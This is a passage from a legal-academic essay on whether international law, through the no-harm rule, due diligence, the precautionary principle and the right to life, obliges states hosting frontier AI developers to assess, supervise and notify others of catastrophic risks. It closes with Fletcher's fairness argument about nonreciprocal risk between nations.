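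Expected deaths are still not the legal test. The International Law Commission refers to the "combined effect" of probability and magnitude, but it gives no formula or minimum number, and the assessment depends on the facts of each case. A formula would also be easy to abuse, because with a large enough population, someone could make almost any activity look deadly by inventing a tiny probability. A chance of one in ten million still yields 650 expected deaths abroad, and nobody could show that the true chance was one in ten million rather than zero. A court would want evidence for the probability before it considered the number of expected deaths.

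The size of the risk affects whether the duty exists and how much care a state must take, but it cannot show whether the state has broken the rule. A host state would comply even with 65 million expected deaths if it took all the care that such a danger demands, while one that did nothing about 650,000 would be in breach. An exposed state also could not claim compensation for 1% of the harm from a catastrophe that never happened.

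### What the host states know

Corfu Channel is the oldest authority for the third premise, since Albania had to answer for a minefield that it must have known about. The International Law Commission also asks what a state should have known. It judges risk as a properly informed observer would, so an activity may be risky even if the people running it underestimate the danger. But harm that no such observer could have foreseen does not prove that there was a risk beforehand. The Commission adds that an activity can become risky after it has begun, for example when an earthquake makes a safe reservoir dangerous or new scientific knowledge reveals a weakness in a structure thought to be sound. Work on language models that looked harmless in 2019 could later come under the rule in the same way.

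Host governments would find it hard to claim that they did not know of the risk. In November 2023 the United States, China and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) collect other official warnings from the same period in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Britain's deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and China's representative at the Bletchley summit called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". The signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* later warned governments that many experts expect meaningful human control to become harder to maintain in the coming years. Even President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which aims to remove regulation, calls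 for official evaluation of frontier models for national-security risks.

These statements prove that governments have heard the warning, but not that it is right. Mentioning extinction in a speech does not commit a politician to any particular probability of it. However, a state must respond even to plausible indications of danger, and a government that has publicly acknowledged a possible catastrophe will have trouble arguing later that the indications were implausible.

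A state might know about the danger in general but nothing about a particular training run. The International Law Commission treats finding out as part of the duty, so a state must take appropriate measures to identify which activities on its territory are dangerous, and must keep doing so. A government that has never asked its developers what they are training could not use its ignorance as an excuse.

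### Care before harm

The fourth premise rests mainly on the 2025 climate opinion, in which the ICJ held that the duty arises when the risk does and that a state can breach it before anyone is harmed. Lawyers who think there is no breach until harm occurs would reject this premise even if they accepted the other three.

The *Alabama* arbitration helps show how much care the duty demands. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that the Confederacy used against Northern shipping, and the United States claimed compensation from Britain, which was neutral. Britain argued that a state need take only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States asked for "a diligence proportioned to the magnitude of the subject". In 1872 the arbitrators leaned towards the American definition and criticised Britain for overlooking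 a neutral state's duty to amend inadequate laws. The International Law Commission uses the case to explain due diligence today. On this reasoning, a host state could not defend itself by saying that its legislature had given no agency power over AI training. The United States would find this awkward to deny now, because it won the same point against Britain.

The Commission expects states to take much more care in designing policy for ultrahazardous activities and to enforce it much more vigorously. Rich and capable states must also do more than poor ones, so the richest host states would face the most demanding version of the rule. They would also have to keep up with the technology, because precautions that were reasonable for one generation of models may be inadequate for the next.

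Opponents mostly dispute the second and fourth premises. They point out that the prevention articles cover only harm caused through physical consequences, and they doubt that custom or the precautionary principle extends a rule about pollution to AGI.

### The right to life as another route

Druzin and colleagues, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, saw a gap in the literature on whether international law obliges states to deal with AI as a threat to human survival. They conclude that it does, but the no-harm rule plays only a small part in their reasoning. They argue first that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and then that the right to life obliges states to apply it to AI. Druzin had already signed a public statement on the extinction risk from AI, so he was not neutral on the question.

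They distinguish dangers that scientists agree on, possible dangers whose likelihood is unclear, and dangers whose existence scientists dispute. They place extinction by AI in the last group and argue that precaution covers it, because by the time anyone has proof it may be too late to act. They compare this argument to the position of the small island states in the 1991 climate negotiations, when many governments wanted firmer science. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, answered that "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

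Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle extends beyond the environment, citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety. They also argue that environmental law always aimed to protect human life. The evidence is mixed, and they report some of the contrary evidence. A trade panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle.

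Lawyers also disagree about what precaution demands. The weakest interpretation only permits a government to act early, though a state that restricted an AI product could still use the principle to defend itself in a trade dispute. Druzin and colleagues adopt a stronger interpretation, under which the government must act. They rely on the 2011 ITLOS opinion, on European Union judgments about health risks, and on a case in which the European Court of Human Rights found against Romania for failing to assess certain industrial risks properly and to inform the public. The strongest interpretation would require whoever wants to carry on an activity to prove it safe. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI developers, who are best placed to understand their own products, but concede that it lacks sufficient international support.

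They answer the objection that AI's benefits are certain and its dangers speculative by drawing on the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of precaution. Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. In such cases, he would have regulators choose the cheapest effective precautions without first requiring proof that the benefits exceed the costs.

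The second stage is about human rights. The prohibition on arbitrary killing binds states, not companies, so it covers AI that a state builds or uses itself but not most frontier developers. Druzin and colleagues therefore rely on the positive side of the right to life, which obliges a state to protect people from others, including private businesses. This duty extends to non-human threats. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to a natural disaster, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has applied it to disease. It would also cover an AI system that had escaped human control.

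Uncertainty is the harder problem. In a 1998 case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights required a "real and immediate risk" to the life of particular people, and the risk from a possible future AGI would not meet that test. Druzin and colleagues argue that the law has since moved beyond it. In a 2019 statement, the Human Rights Committee held that states must act against reasonably foreseeable threats and can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. In 2022, the Committee considered a claim against Australia by Torres Strait islanders whose islands might become uninhabitable within ten to fifteen years. The European Court has also required states to control dangerous sites such as a rubbish tip and a reservoir.

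These cases only partly support the argument. The Committee did not find that Australia had violated the islanders' right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. The rubbish tip and the reservoir were familiar hazards close to people's homes. So the decisions show that a threat to life need not be imminent, but they are much weaker authority for a duty to act on a threat whose existence experts dispute.

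### Extending the right to life to people abroad

Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's jurisdiction, which would leave out nearly everyone in other states exposed to the risk. To include them, Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights on human rights and the environment. The court held that states may be responsible for significant damage to people outside their territory if the damage results from activities that originate in their territory or are under their authority or effective control. On this view, the United States would owe care to people in Kenya when overseeing an American laboratory.

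Druzin and colleagues think it clear that this applies to any threat to life, including AI. That inference is hasty, because the opinion was about environmental damage and the court drew on the established duty to prevent cross-border harm. The right-to-life argument is therefore not fully independent of the no-harm rule, and someone who thinks that rule covers only pollution could say the same of the court's extension. The Human Rights Committee provides broader support. In its 2019 statement, it told states to regulate activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people elsewhere.

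A 2024 decision of the European Court of Human Rights points the other way. The court rejected a claim by six young people in Portugal against 32 other states over greenhouse gas emissions, because the applicants were not within those states' jurisdiction. That decision matters for the United Kingdom and France. The two main host states, the United States and China, pose a different difficulty. The United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, which the Inter-American Court interprets. It has ratified the Covenant but maintains that it protects only people on American territory. China has not ratified the Covenant. Druzin and colleagues can reply that the right to life is also customary law and binds every state. They would then need to show that custom extends the right to people abroad, which is harder than showing that the right exists.

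### What each route gains

| | No-harm rule | Right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right | The exposed state | Each person whose life is at risk |
| What it protects | People, property and the environment in other states | Human life, in the host state as well as abroad |
| When the duty begins | At a risk of significant harm | At a reasonably foreseeable threat to life |
| How it reaches people abroad | Directly, because harm abroad is its subject | Through the host state's control over the activity, which courts dispute |
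| What it adds | Notice to other states and consultation with them | Investigation of deaths and a remedy for victims |

The right to life avoids the no-harm rule's weakest point, because a threat to life does not have to be carried by something physical like smoke or water. A lawyer relying on it therefore need not show that a computer program resembles a factory. The right also covers Americans and Chinese, whose protection the no-harm rule leaves to their own governments. It has standing institutions that hear complaints and question governments, whereas a state at risk that brings a no-harm claim must first find a court with jurisdiction. These institutions offer less of an advantage against the states that matter most here, since neither the United States nor China lets individuals bring complaints to the Human Rights Committee.

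The no-harm rule clearly covers harm to people abroad. It also covers more kinds of damage than the right to life does, such as an AI-driven attack that wiped out a country's financial records without killing anyone. Exposed governments would benefit directly, because a host state would have to tell them about the danger and listen to their response. A government could invoke both, relying on the right to life for the value at stake and on the no-harm rule for the obligation owed to its own state.

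Some lawyers apply the precautionary principle to AGI without relying on human rights law. In October 2025, Martin and Kelly cited the ICJ's climate opinion in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* and wrote that the principle is "surely applicable" to AGI, because the possible harm is enormous even if the probability is low. Their short post does not explain how a principle of environmental law comes to govern software. They use the principle mainly to argue for negotiating a new treaty. That is consistent with a duty already existing, since a general duty may need detailed rules, but it does not prove that one exists.

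Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, starts from the harm, arguing that AI governance has concentrated on prevention and neglected compensation, although no one can foresee every failure. Tran's examples of cross-border harm range from the case of an Australian mayor who considered legal action after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal to catastrophes too large for any single state to handle. Tran looks to nuclear liability and vaccine injury schemes for possible models, including strict liability and shared compensation funds. Such a fund would fill a gap in the no-harm rule, under which a state that took proper care owes nothing for an accident. But it would be useless after an extinction and of limited use after anything close to one, so the law can address harms of that size only by preventing them.

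### What a host state would have to do

If the argument succeeds, a host state would first have to obtain an assessment of what a model might do abroad, including how likely the developer was to lose control of it, before allowing a dangerous training run. The International Law Commission would also require an assessment before any major change to an activity, such as the large-scale use of new technology. For AI, this could mean a new assessment when a developer gave an existing model new tools or let it work without supervision.

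The state would then have to supervise the laboratories through an enforced system of permission and inspection, though it would not have to run them. Druzin and colleagues derive much the same duty from the right to life. European human rights judgments require states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues also argue that developers should not escape responsibility because their systems are unpredictable, since going ahead despite a grave and unpredictable risk makes them more responsible. Their article does not specify what form regulation should take.

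**Notice** is difficult in practice because an uncontrolled AI system might endanger everyone, whereas a factory endangers one or two neighbours. A host state might therefore have to inform more than 190 governments. It could do this through an international organisation, whose help the prevention articles require states to seek when necessary. Governments would need source code less than they would need a description of the danger, the safeguards, and whom to call if the safeguards failed.

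The last element is **cooperation**. In a 2001 dispute between Ireland and the United Kingdom over a nuclear fuel plant, ITLOS ordered the two states to exchange information about the risks and work out how to deal with them. Martin and Kelly go further and propose a binding convention, limited to frontier and AGI development, that would set the conditions under which developers may work and require reporting and verification. They report that many people want such research done in sealed facilities, like the laboratories that handle the most lethal pathogens. They admit that checking compliance would be far harder than with nuclear weapons, and suggest that the leading AI states could begin among themselves.

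These steps differ in legal force. The ICJ has confirmed that the duties to assess, notify and consult are part of general international law. The rule that the state must authorise each dangerous activity in advance comes from the prevention articles. The United Nations' page on the Commission's work, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, lists no treaty based on those articles.

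None of this creates an automatic duty to stop. The prevention articles cover lawful activities and give affected states no veto. The International Law Commission adds that a state's failure to take care does not make the activity itself unlawful. Even for laboratories already operating when the rules took effect, the host state would decide whether work should pause while they applied for permission.

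Due diligence could still require a host state to stop a developer in a particular case. If a developer breaks the conditions of its permission, the state may have to withdraw it. The case is harder when a careful developer's own assessment finds a real chance of disaster that no known safeguard would reduce. A government that approved the training run anyway could hardly claim to have taken all appropriate measures. Druzin and colleagues go further and would keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects, including any threat to human existence, "are fully understood". This would come close to banning today's frontier models, and it depends on the reversed burden of proof that they concede most states have not accepted.

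## The view that the rule does not reach AGI

A lawyer can accept every decision from Trail Smelter to the climate opinion and still deny that the no-harm rule covers AGI. Sceptics argue that a rule courts developed for smoke, rivers and greenhouse gases does not set out how a government should supervise a company that trains computer programs. There is no ruling on frontier AI to cite, so they draw on the wording of the International Law Commission's prevention articles, government statements about cyber operations, and trade disputes about food.

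### Physical consequences

The prevention articles apply only to activities that risk harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission explains in its commentary that the activity itself must have a physical quality and that the harm must result from that quality. In its example, the articles cover the danger that a store of weapons explodes, because that danger comes from the stored materials, but not the danger that someone will use the weapons in a war.

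Training a frontier model has physical effects, since data centres use electricity and water and give off heat, but the catastrophe people fear would come from what the finished system can do. A strict reading of the articles would exclude frontier AI altogether. On a looser reading, the activity need only lead to a physical event in another state, so whether frontier AI is covered depends on the kind of danger.

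| Danger | What reaches the exposed state | Does someone else's decision come in between? | Fit with the prevention articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in software that many countries share | Failed services and lost records | No | Poor, unless machinery fails and people are hurt |
| AI-assisted cyber intrusion | Data sent over networks, and sometimes damaged equipment | Yes, if a person directs the attack | Poor, because it resembles the use of stored weapons |
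| An engineered pathogen | An infectious organism | Yes, whoever makes and releases it | Good for the state where someone makes the pathogen, weak for the state where a company trained the model |
| Loss of control | Copies of the system, and whatever they do | No | Disputed, because it resembles an explosion at the store but travels as code |

A pathogen is as physical as sulphur dioxide, but if someone in a third country makes it with a model's help, that country is the state of origin. The developer's host state has only allowed a company to supply the advice. A sceptic would compare the model to a chemistry textbook, which no state has a duty to keep from foreigners. A model that corrects a beginner's mistakes at each step does much more than a textbook, which is a good reason to require safeguards, but this extra help does not give the developer's work the physical quality required by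 the commentary.

Loss of control fits the articles better in one respect, because the danger comes from the developer's own system, as an explosion comes from stored materials. The sceptic can still object that code is not a physical substance. The best reply is that the Commission chose the phrase "physical consequences" to exclude matters such as interest rates, and had no reason to exclude dangerous machines. If an escaped system shut down a power station and people froze, they would have suffered a physical consequence. This reply fits the purpose of the phrase better than its wording, and it does not cover a country that lost only its financial records.

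Sceptics can draw a second argument from the case law. The ICJ was protecting the environment when it applied the duty of prevention to pulp mills, a road and the climate. The Institut de Droit International's 2025 resolution on harm prevention defined the environment as the Earth's natural elements, "in particular water, air, soil, fauna and flora", which do not include a bank's computers.

However, the Corfu Channel case was about ships and mines, and the Tehran case was about an embassy. The limit to physical harm may also reflect how the Commission organised its work more than it reflects custom. Penelope Ridings, a member of the Commission, notes in *La diligence due en droit international* (2024) that the first rapporteur meant to cover every activity on a state's territory that causes harm abroad, and that the Commission then confined the work to the physical environment. She considers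 that due diligence extends beyond environmental damage, and she names the development of AI among the new fields where it is relevant. She wrote this in a proposal that the Commission study the subject, so it is a reason to examine the question but does not settle it.

Relying on Corfu Channel also has drawbacks for the exposed states. Its ban on knowingly letting one's territory be used against other states' rights does not require a state to assess a project in advance or consult anyone. It also presupposes an act that infringes some right. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk to European governments' legal advisers, asked which rights would trigger such a duty and left the question open. An accidental loss of control might not count as an act against anyone's rights until the system did something in another country. The knowledge requirement is also uncertain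 because, as Ridings points out, "knowingly" appears in the English text of the judgment but has no equivalent in the French.

So the law that clearly extends beyond pollution requires less of a host state than environmental law does. The duties that exposed states would most like to invoke, such as assessment and notice, come from environmental cases.

### Cyberspace, the closest precedent

Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether they owe one another due diligence over cyber operations. Like AI, these operations consist of code, often come from private individuals, and cross borders without anything physical moving. If states had accepted a binding duty over cyber operations, extending it to AI would be a short step.

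In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States, China, Russia and Britain, agreed on a voluntary norm that states "should not knowingly allow" anyone to use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. In the part of their report on binding law, they wrote that states *must* not use proxies to commit such acts, but only that states *should* seek to stop others from committing them on their territory.

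A second group explained the norm in 2021. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, summarises the group's explanation. A state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the wrongful act or if another state has notified it in good faith. It should then take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity, but it need not monitor all activity on its networks. This is a duty to respond to a particular attack, whereas an exposed state worried about AGI wants laboratories to be supervised before anything has gone wrong.

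Independent experts went further than the governments. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which international lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, presents due diligence as binding law. Its Rule 6 requires a state not to let others use its territory for cyber operations that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences for that state. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations. But the experts did not accept a general duty to take preventive measures against future attacks. Even if their rule is law, it is far from enough to support the argument about AGI.

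### What the governments said

In July 2021 the UN published statements by fifteen governments on international law in cyberspace, as document A/76/136. Britain wrote that because states had called the due diligence norm non-binding, there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace. The United States said more broadly that it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* that would make due diligence a general obligation under international law. That position would also apply to AI, and the United States has the most frontier AI developers.

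Israel reached a similar conclusion outside the UN document, in a December 2020 speech by its deputy attorney general. He saw governments cooperating voluntarily, but no widespread practice that they regarded as legally required. New Zealand said the same month that it was not yet convinced a cyber-specific duty had formed.

Norway and the Netherlands took the opposite view in the 2021 document. The Dutch government acknowledged that not all countries agreed, but it regarded due diligence as an obligation in its own right, so a state that failed to exercise it might commit a wrongful act. Germany, Japan, Estonia, Romania and Switzerland also supported a legal duty. Finland had done so in a separate paper in 2020, and its reasoning is the most useful to exposed states. Finland held that a state may not knowingly allow activities on its territory that cause serious harm to other states, whether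 or not those activities involve computers, and that a new technology does not require a new customary rule.

The British and Finnish positions differ more over method than over facts. Britain looks for state practice on the particular activity and finds too little, while Finland starts from a general rule and asks whether anything excludes the activity. Britain's reliance on the word "voluntary" is not conclusive, because a voluntary norm can repeat a legal duty. The same list of eleven norms includes respect for human rights online, which is already a legal obligation. Still, governments' agreement to a voluntary norm is hard to treat as evidence of *opinio juris*.

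Support for a binding duty has grown since. The African Union affirmed one in a common position in 2024. Later that year the European Union issued a declaration on international law in cyberspace. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5*, a summary of the UN cyber talks, presents the declaration as a sign of growing consensus on subjects that include due diligence. Together, the two organisations include about eighty of the 193 UN member states. China's 2021 paper on sovereignty in cyberspace also opposed states knowingly letting their territory be used for cyber activities that harm other states' security. EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence*, a study of whether the Corfu Channel rule extends to cyberspace, nonetheless finds differences between European and Chinese views.

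The UN text has changed much less. When the UN working group open to all members (the OEWG) ended in 2025, its final report again recalled "voluntary, non-binding norms". Digital Watch reported that the EU, Switzerland and Canada were among those disappointed that the draft did not adequately reflect the discussions of due diligence. In June 2026, UNIDIR still described states as divided over the duty's legal status, the knowledge and conduct it requires, and the level of harm that triggers it.

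This record is a serious problem for the claim that a *specific* custom on AI exists, because states have had far longer to form one on hacking and have not done so. The sceptic can add that the ICJ, when it looks for a new custom, pays particular attention to the states whose interests the rule specially affects, and the United States would be one of them. States exposed to the risk could answer that a possible catastrophe specially affects them too.

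The comparison with cyber is less damaging to the claim that a general rule already covers AI. Some governments resist a cyber duty because they fear having to police millions of computers, many of which criminals have hijacked without the owners' knowledge. That concern has little force for AI, because a host state would have to supervise only a few large companies that it can already identify. But the American position does not rest on the difficulty of policing networks, and a court would have to reject that position before holding the United States to due diligence over AI on the basis of custom alone.

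### Precaution beyond the environment

The no-harm rule covers disastrous harm even when its probability is low, but a state exposed to the risk may be unable to show any probability. It would then rely on the precautionary principle, which sceptics say also belongs to environmental law.

Their strongest support comes from two trade disputes. In the Hormones case, the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. Europe argued that the precautionary principle was a rule of customary international law. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether it was, but observed that, at least outside environmental law, the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". It ruled against Europe because the ban was not based on a proper risk assessment. In 2006 the panel in the Biotech case, about European delays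 in approving genetically modified products, again left the principle's status open. Even Arie Trouwborst, a Dutch lawyer who supports the principle and interprets it as a duty to act, wrote in 2007 that its reach in general international law "is restricted to the environment".

Druzin and colleagues cite all three authorities in their notes but reach the opposite conclusion. They rely on the treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, a leading textbook that finds a role for precaution outside environmental law, and a European Union court that extended it to health and consumer safety. They support their claim that environmental law always aimed to protect human life by citing the Rio Declaration, which places human beings at the centre of its concerns, and the Stockholm Declaration, which mentions the right to life.

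Much of this evidence is weaker than it appears. Under the trade agreement on food safety, a government "may" adopt provisional measures when the science is insufficient. This permits a state to protect its own population, but an exposed state wants to oblige another state to act. The European court was interpreting EU law, which does not bind the United States or China. The declarations could protect people by protecting their surroundings without covering every threat to people.

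The trade rulings are weak evidence in the other direction, because they left the question open and both predate the 2011 ITLOS opinion, which made precaution part of due diligence. If a host state owes due diligence over AI on some other ground, the exposed state may not need a separate principle of precaution for AI. The sceptic can still answer that the 2011 opinion was about deep-seabed mining and the 2024 and 2025 opinions were about the climate. Precaution has become much stronger since the trade rulings, but only within environmental law.

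### A danger too speculative for the law

Even if the rule covered software, it would apply only where the risk was foreseeable. In 2024 the Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby, opposed a California bill on frontier models, saying it would make developers write "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The state's governor vetoed the bill. Druzin and colleagues observe that opponents of regulation use the lack of scientific agreement as a reason to do nothing about the threat to human survival.

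The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful argument in a 2024 essay, which examined three ways to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters could count similar past events, but there are none. They could derive the probability from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of AI. Or they could ask experts, but nobody can check whether experts forecast this kind of event well. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the resulting numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they called catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues harmful aims of its own, a speculative risk, meaning that we do not know whether the true risk is zero.

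A lawyer for a host state could build a strong defence on this. The harm must be foreseeable to a properly informed observer, and someone who cannot tell a small risk from no risk can foresee very little. In the climate opinion, the Court could rely on decades of agreed science. If an expert's worried guess were enough, any state could demand an assessment of any foreign technology that someone imagined might cause harm.

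The objection that the harm is speculative is stronger for some dangers than for others. Attackers already use AI in cyber operations, so that harm is real, though a court could still find a particular attack too minor to fall under the rule. Harm from AI-assisted pathogen development is less certain, but the steps leading to it are familiar, since laboratories handle dangerous organisms and epidemics spread. Loss of control depends on how future systems behave. A host state therefore cannot dismiss all the risks of frontier AI by showing that the most extreme one is speculative.

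A speculative risk does not justify doing nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor define a speculative risk as one where further observation or research might resolve the uncertainty. Such research fits the first step the ICJ required in the case of Costa Rica's road, which was to find out whether there was a significant risk. The objection is therefore stronger against a ban on training than against a duty to test models and investigate how they fail. A sceptic can still argue that even a duty to investigate requires some initial evidence, and the law does not specify how much.

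### Pandemics and solar geoengineering

Two other proposals show how far lawyers are willing to extend the rule. In *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm* (2023), the American law professor Miller asks whether China might be responsible for COVID-19, which he says caused perhaps twenty million deaths. He argues that the rule in Trail Smelter is about harm that crosses a border because a government failed to regulate something at home, and that pollution is only one example. The injured state would need clear and convincing evidence that activity in China caused serious harm in its own territory, which for Miller includes harm to human health and the economy. He does not claim to have established the facts about the outbreak.

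He would also reduce the remedy when the injured state had helped make the harm worse. A government that ignored the virus for weeks would recover less. The same reasoning could reduce the claim of an exposed state that had put an unreliable AI system in charge of its hospitals.

Miller acknowledges that other lawyers disagree. Sophie Capicchiano Young and Chimène Keitner both questioned whether China could be liable and whether pursuing a remedy was practical. No state has brought an international claim against China over the pandemic, so Miller's argument lacks the state practice it needs. The absence of claims does not show that the rule covers only pollution, since governments had diplomatic reasons for restraint and would have struggled to find a court with jurisdiction. States had also already agreed to health regulations that require them to notify the World Health Organization of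 dangerous outbreaks, so they did not have to rely on a general rule for that duty, whereas no comparable treaty covers frontier AI.

Miller, who testified to a US Senate committee on holding China to account, points out that these rules also set standards for the United States. An American government that used his argument against a laboratory in Wuhan would struggle to reject it when another country applied it to a laboratory in San Francisco.

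Nobody has yet used solar geoengineering on a large scale. In its best-known form, aircraft would spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. This might disrupt the monsoon or damage the ozone layer, and if the spraying stopped suddenly, temperatures would jump. No treaty deals specifically with it. In *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, Sulyok (2025) argues that the customary duty of prevention already limits what states may do, before any harm has occurred. Under the strictest of the three interpretations she sets out, a state must give up a technology that it cannot reconcile with that duty.

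She finds it striking that policy discussions of geoengineering overlook existing law, because people discussing AI clearly acknowledge that legal duties can exist before an invention does. Those who doubt that the no-harm rule applies to AGI could accept that some duties exist in advance and still deny that the no-harm rule is one of them.

Sulyok openly reports the weakness in her case, which is that no international judgment has yet found a breach of the forward-looking part of the duty where no material harm had occurred. The ICJ's climate opinion, issued two months after her article, helps her position on this point, although it found no particular state in breach.

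Geoengineering is still an easier case than AGI. It acts on the atmosphere, so its effects are clearly physical and environmental. Its dangers are also better documented. Sulyok cites scholars who rely on high-confidence findings by the UN's climate panel about what would follow if the spraying ended, and no scientific body has made a comparable finding about loss of control over AI. The pandemic argument would extend the rule beyond environmental law, but only to a familiar kind of danger, while the geoengineering argument would apply it to a new technology that clearly affects the environment. An exposed state relying on the rule against AGI would have to extend it beyond environmental law and apply it to a new technology.

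### The Commission's study of due diligence

The International Law Commission may clarify part of this dispute. In 2024 it added due diligence to its long-term programme, based on a proposal by Ridings. Ridings wrote that the Commission had never fully examined due diligence as an independent obligation that extends beyond environmental damage, and that its earlier work had not always been consistent. She proposed comparing fields of law to identify what they have in common, including how much risk triggers the duty and how much a state must know.

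The International Law Commission made due diligence an active topic in May 2025 and appointed Ridings special rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts, according to its *Due diligence in international law*. She introduced her first report on 29 June 2026, according to the Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026). The report surveys the material and the questions to examine. The topic was still in progress when the session ended on 30 July. That day the Commission also took up the identification and consequences of obligations *erga omnes*, which bears on whether a state that has suffered no harm could complain about another's AI policy.

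The members' debate offers support to both sides. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, Oyarzábal (2026) urged caution about using environmental law as a template for other fields, because some of its elements may be too specific to it. He recalled that a study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had stopped work on due diligence because it had no workable method of comparing fields. But he also reported that several states had argued in the climate proceedings that due diligence extends beyond environmental harm and has a lower threshold.

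Oyarzábal suggested treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the prevention principle as its more detailed environmental form, which includes the threshold of significant harm and the duty to assess. Due diligence would be the standard for judging a state's compliance with the prevention principle. If the Commission adopted this scheme, a state exposed to the risk could invoke the no-harm rule against careless supervision of AI, but it would need a further argument to demand an assessment before a training run.

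A finished text may be years away, since the prevention articles took from 1978 to 2001. Even a finished text would not decide the case of AGI. Ridings proposed to leave out how due diligence applies in particular circumstances, along with causation and reparation. The Commission could still say whether states owe a general duty of care that extends beyond environmental harm. The United States has so far declined to accept such a duty.

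## The view that one-way risk between nations is unfair whatever the law says

If the International Law Commission finished its study and concluded that states owe one another no general duty of care over software, a frontier model would still be as dangerous to people in Kenya, and they would still have as little say over it. Some people think this is unfair in itself, and that a legal rule would only recognize the unfairness. Their claim doesn't depend on customary law, but they do have to explain when one party may put another at risk, and philosophers disagree about that at least as much as lawyers disagree about AI.

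In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi as a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas the companies building frontier AI have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

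His complaint is against companies, and Californians could make it just as Kenyans could. A complaint between nations needs a further reason why people in one country wrong people in another by endangering them. The reason usually offered comes from American accident law.

### Fletcher's test

The law professor George Fletcher (1972) argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* that the victim of an accident has a right to compensation when the injury comes from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from any that the victim imposed on the person who caused the injury. He called such a risk nonreciprocal. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so after an ordinary collision neither owner can claim from the other without proving negligence. A family in a house below does nothing to endanger the aircraft, so if one falls on their roof, they can claim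 even if the pilot was not negligent.

Fletcher used the same idea to explain an old English case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mine owner won, but Fletcher thought the mine owner would have lost in textile country, where reservoirs were common and neighbours endangered one another in the same way.

Fletcher based the test on a principle he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, that everyone has a right to as much security from risk as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. He contrasted this with the approach most American courts preferred, which was to compare an activity's costs and benefits for society and leave the victim without compensation if the benefits were larger. Looking back in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), he called his own approach Kantian and the other utilitarian.

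He accepted that society may need to distribute risk unequally, and never said that the pilot must stay on the ground, provided that anyone hurt by more than a fair share of the risk is compensated. So anyone who uses his test to call frontier development unfair has to extend it twice, from private people to states, and from accidents that have happened to accidents that might happen.

### Two builders and a bystander

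In a hypothetical case, states A and B each build AGI and state C does not. If each project carries an independent 1% risk of a global catastrophe, the chance that neither causes one is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. Everyone in all three states therefore faces a 1.99% risk.

| State | Risk it creates | Risk the others impose on it | Total risk it faces | How far it could lower the total by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
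| A | 1% | 1% | 1.99% | To 1% |
| B | 1% | 1% | 1.99% | To 1% |
| C | None | 1.99% | 1.99% | Not at all |

A and B are like the two aircraft, and C is like the house. C can complain that A and B created all of the danger and made all of the decisions about it, but not that it is in more danger than A. The family likewise cannot complain that the pilot is safer than they are, because the pilot would die in the crash too. Lawyers often describe global dangers as "common" to all states. According to Stone (2017), in *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law*, the word suggests that the danger affects every nation and that every nation affects it. In the example, the danger affects every nation, but C does not affect the danger.

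The figure of 1.99% assumes that the two risks are independent. If the projects shared a flaw and could only fail together, the total would be 1%, and if they could never both fail, it would be 2%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about different kinds of danger. Several independent risks add up, but some may be anti-correlated, because learning that an AI takeover is unrealistic could make catastrophic misuse more likely. C's position is the same in all of these cases, because C creates none of the risk.

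C could also remove the unfairness, absurdly, by starting its own project. All three states would then endanger one another equally, and nobody could complain of nonreciprocal risk, but the total risk would have risen to 2.97%. This outcome passes Fletcher's test, so the test is incomplete. His underlying principle handles the case better, because it entitles everyone to the *maximum* security that all can share, and three projects leave everyone less secure than two. By the same principle, A and B are already wronging each other's citizens.

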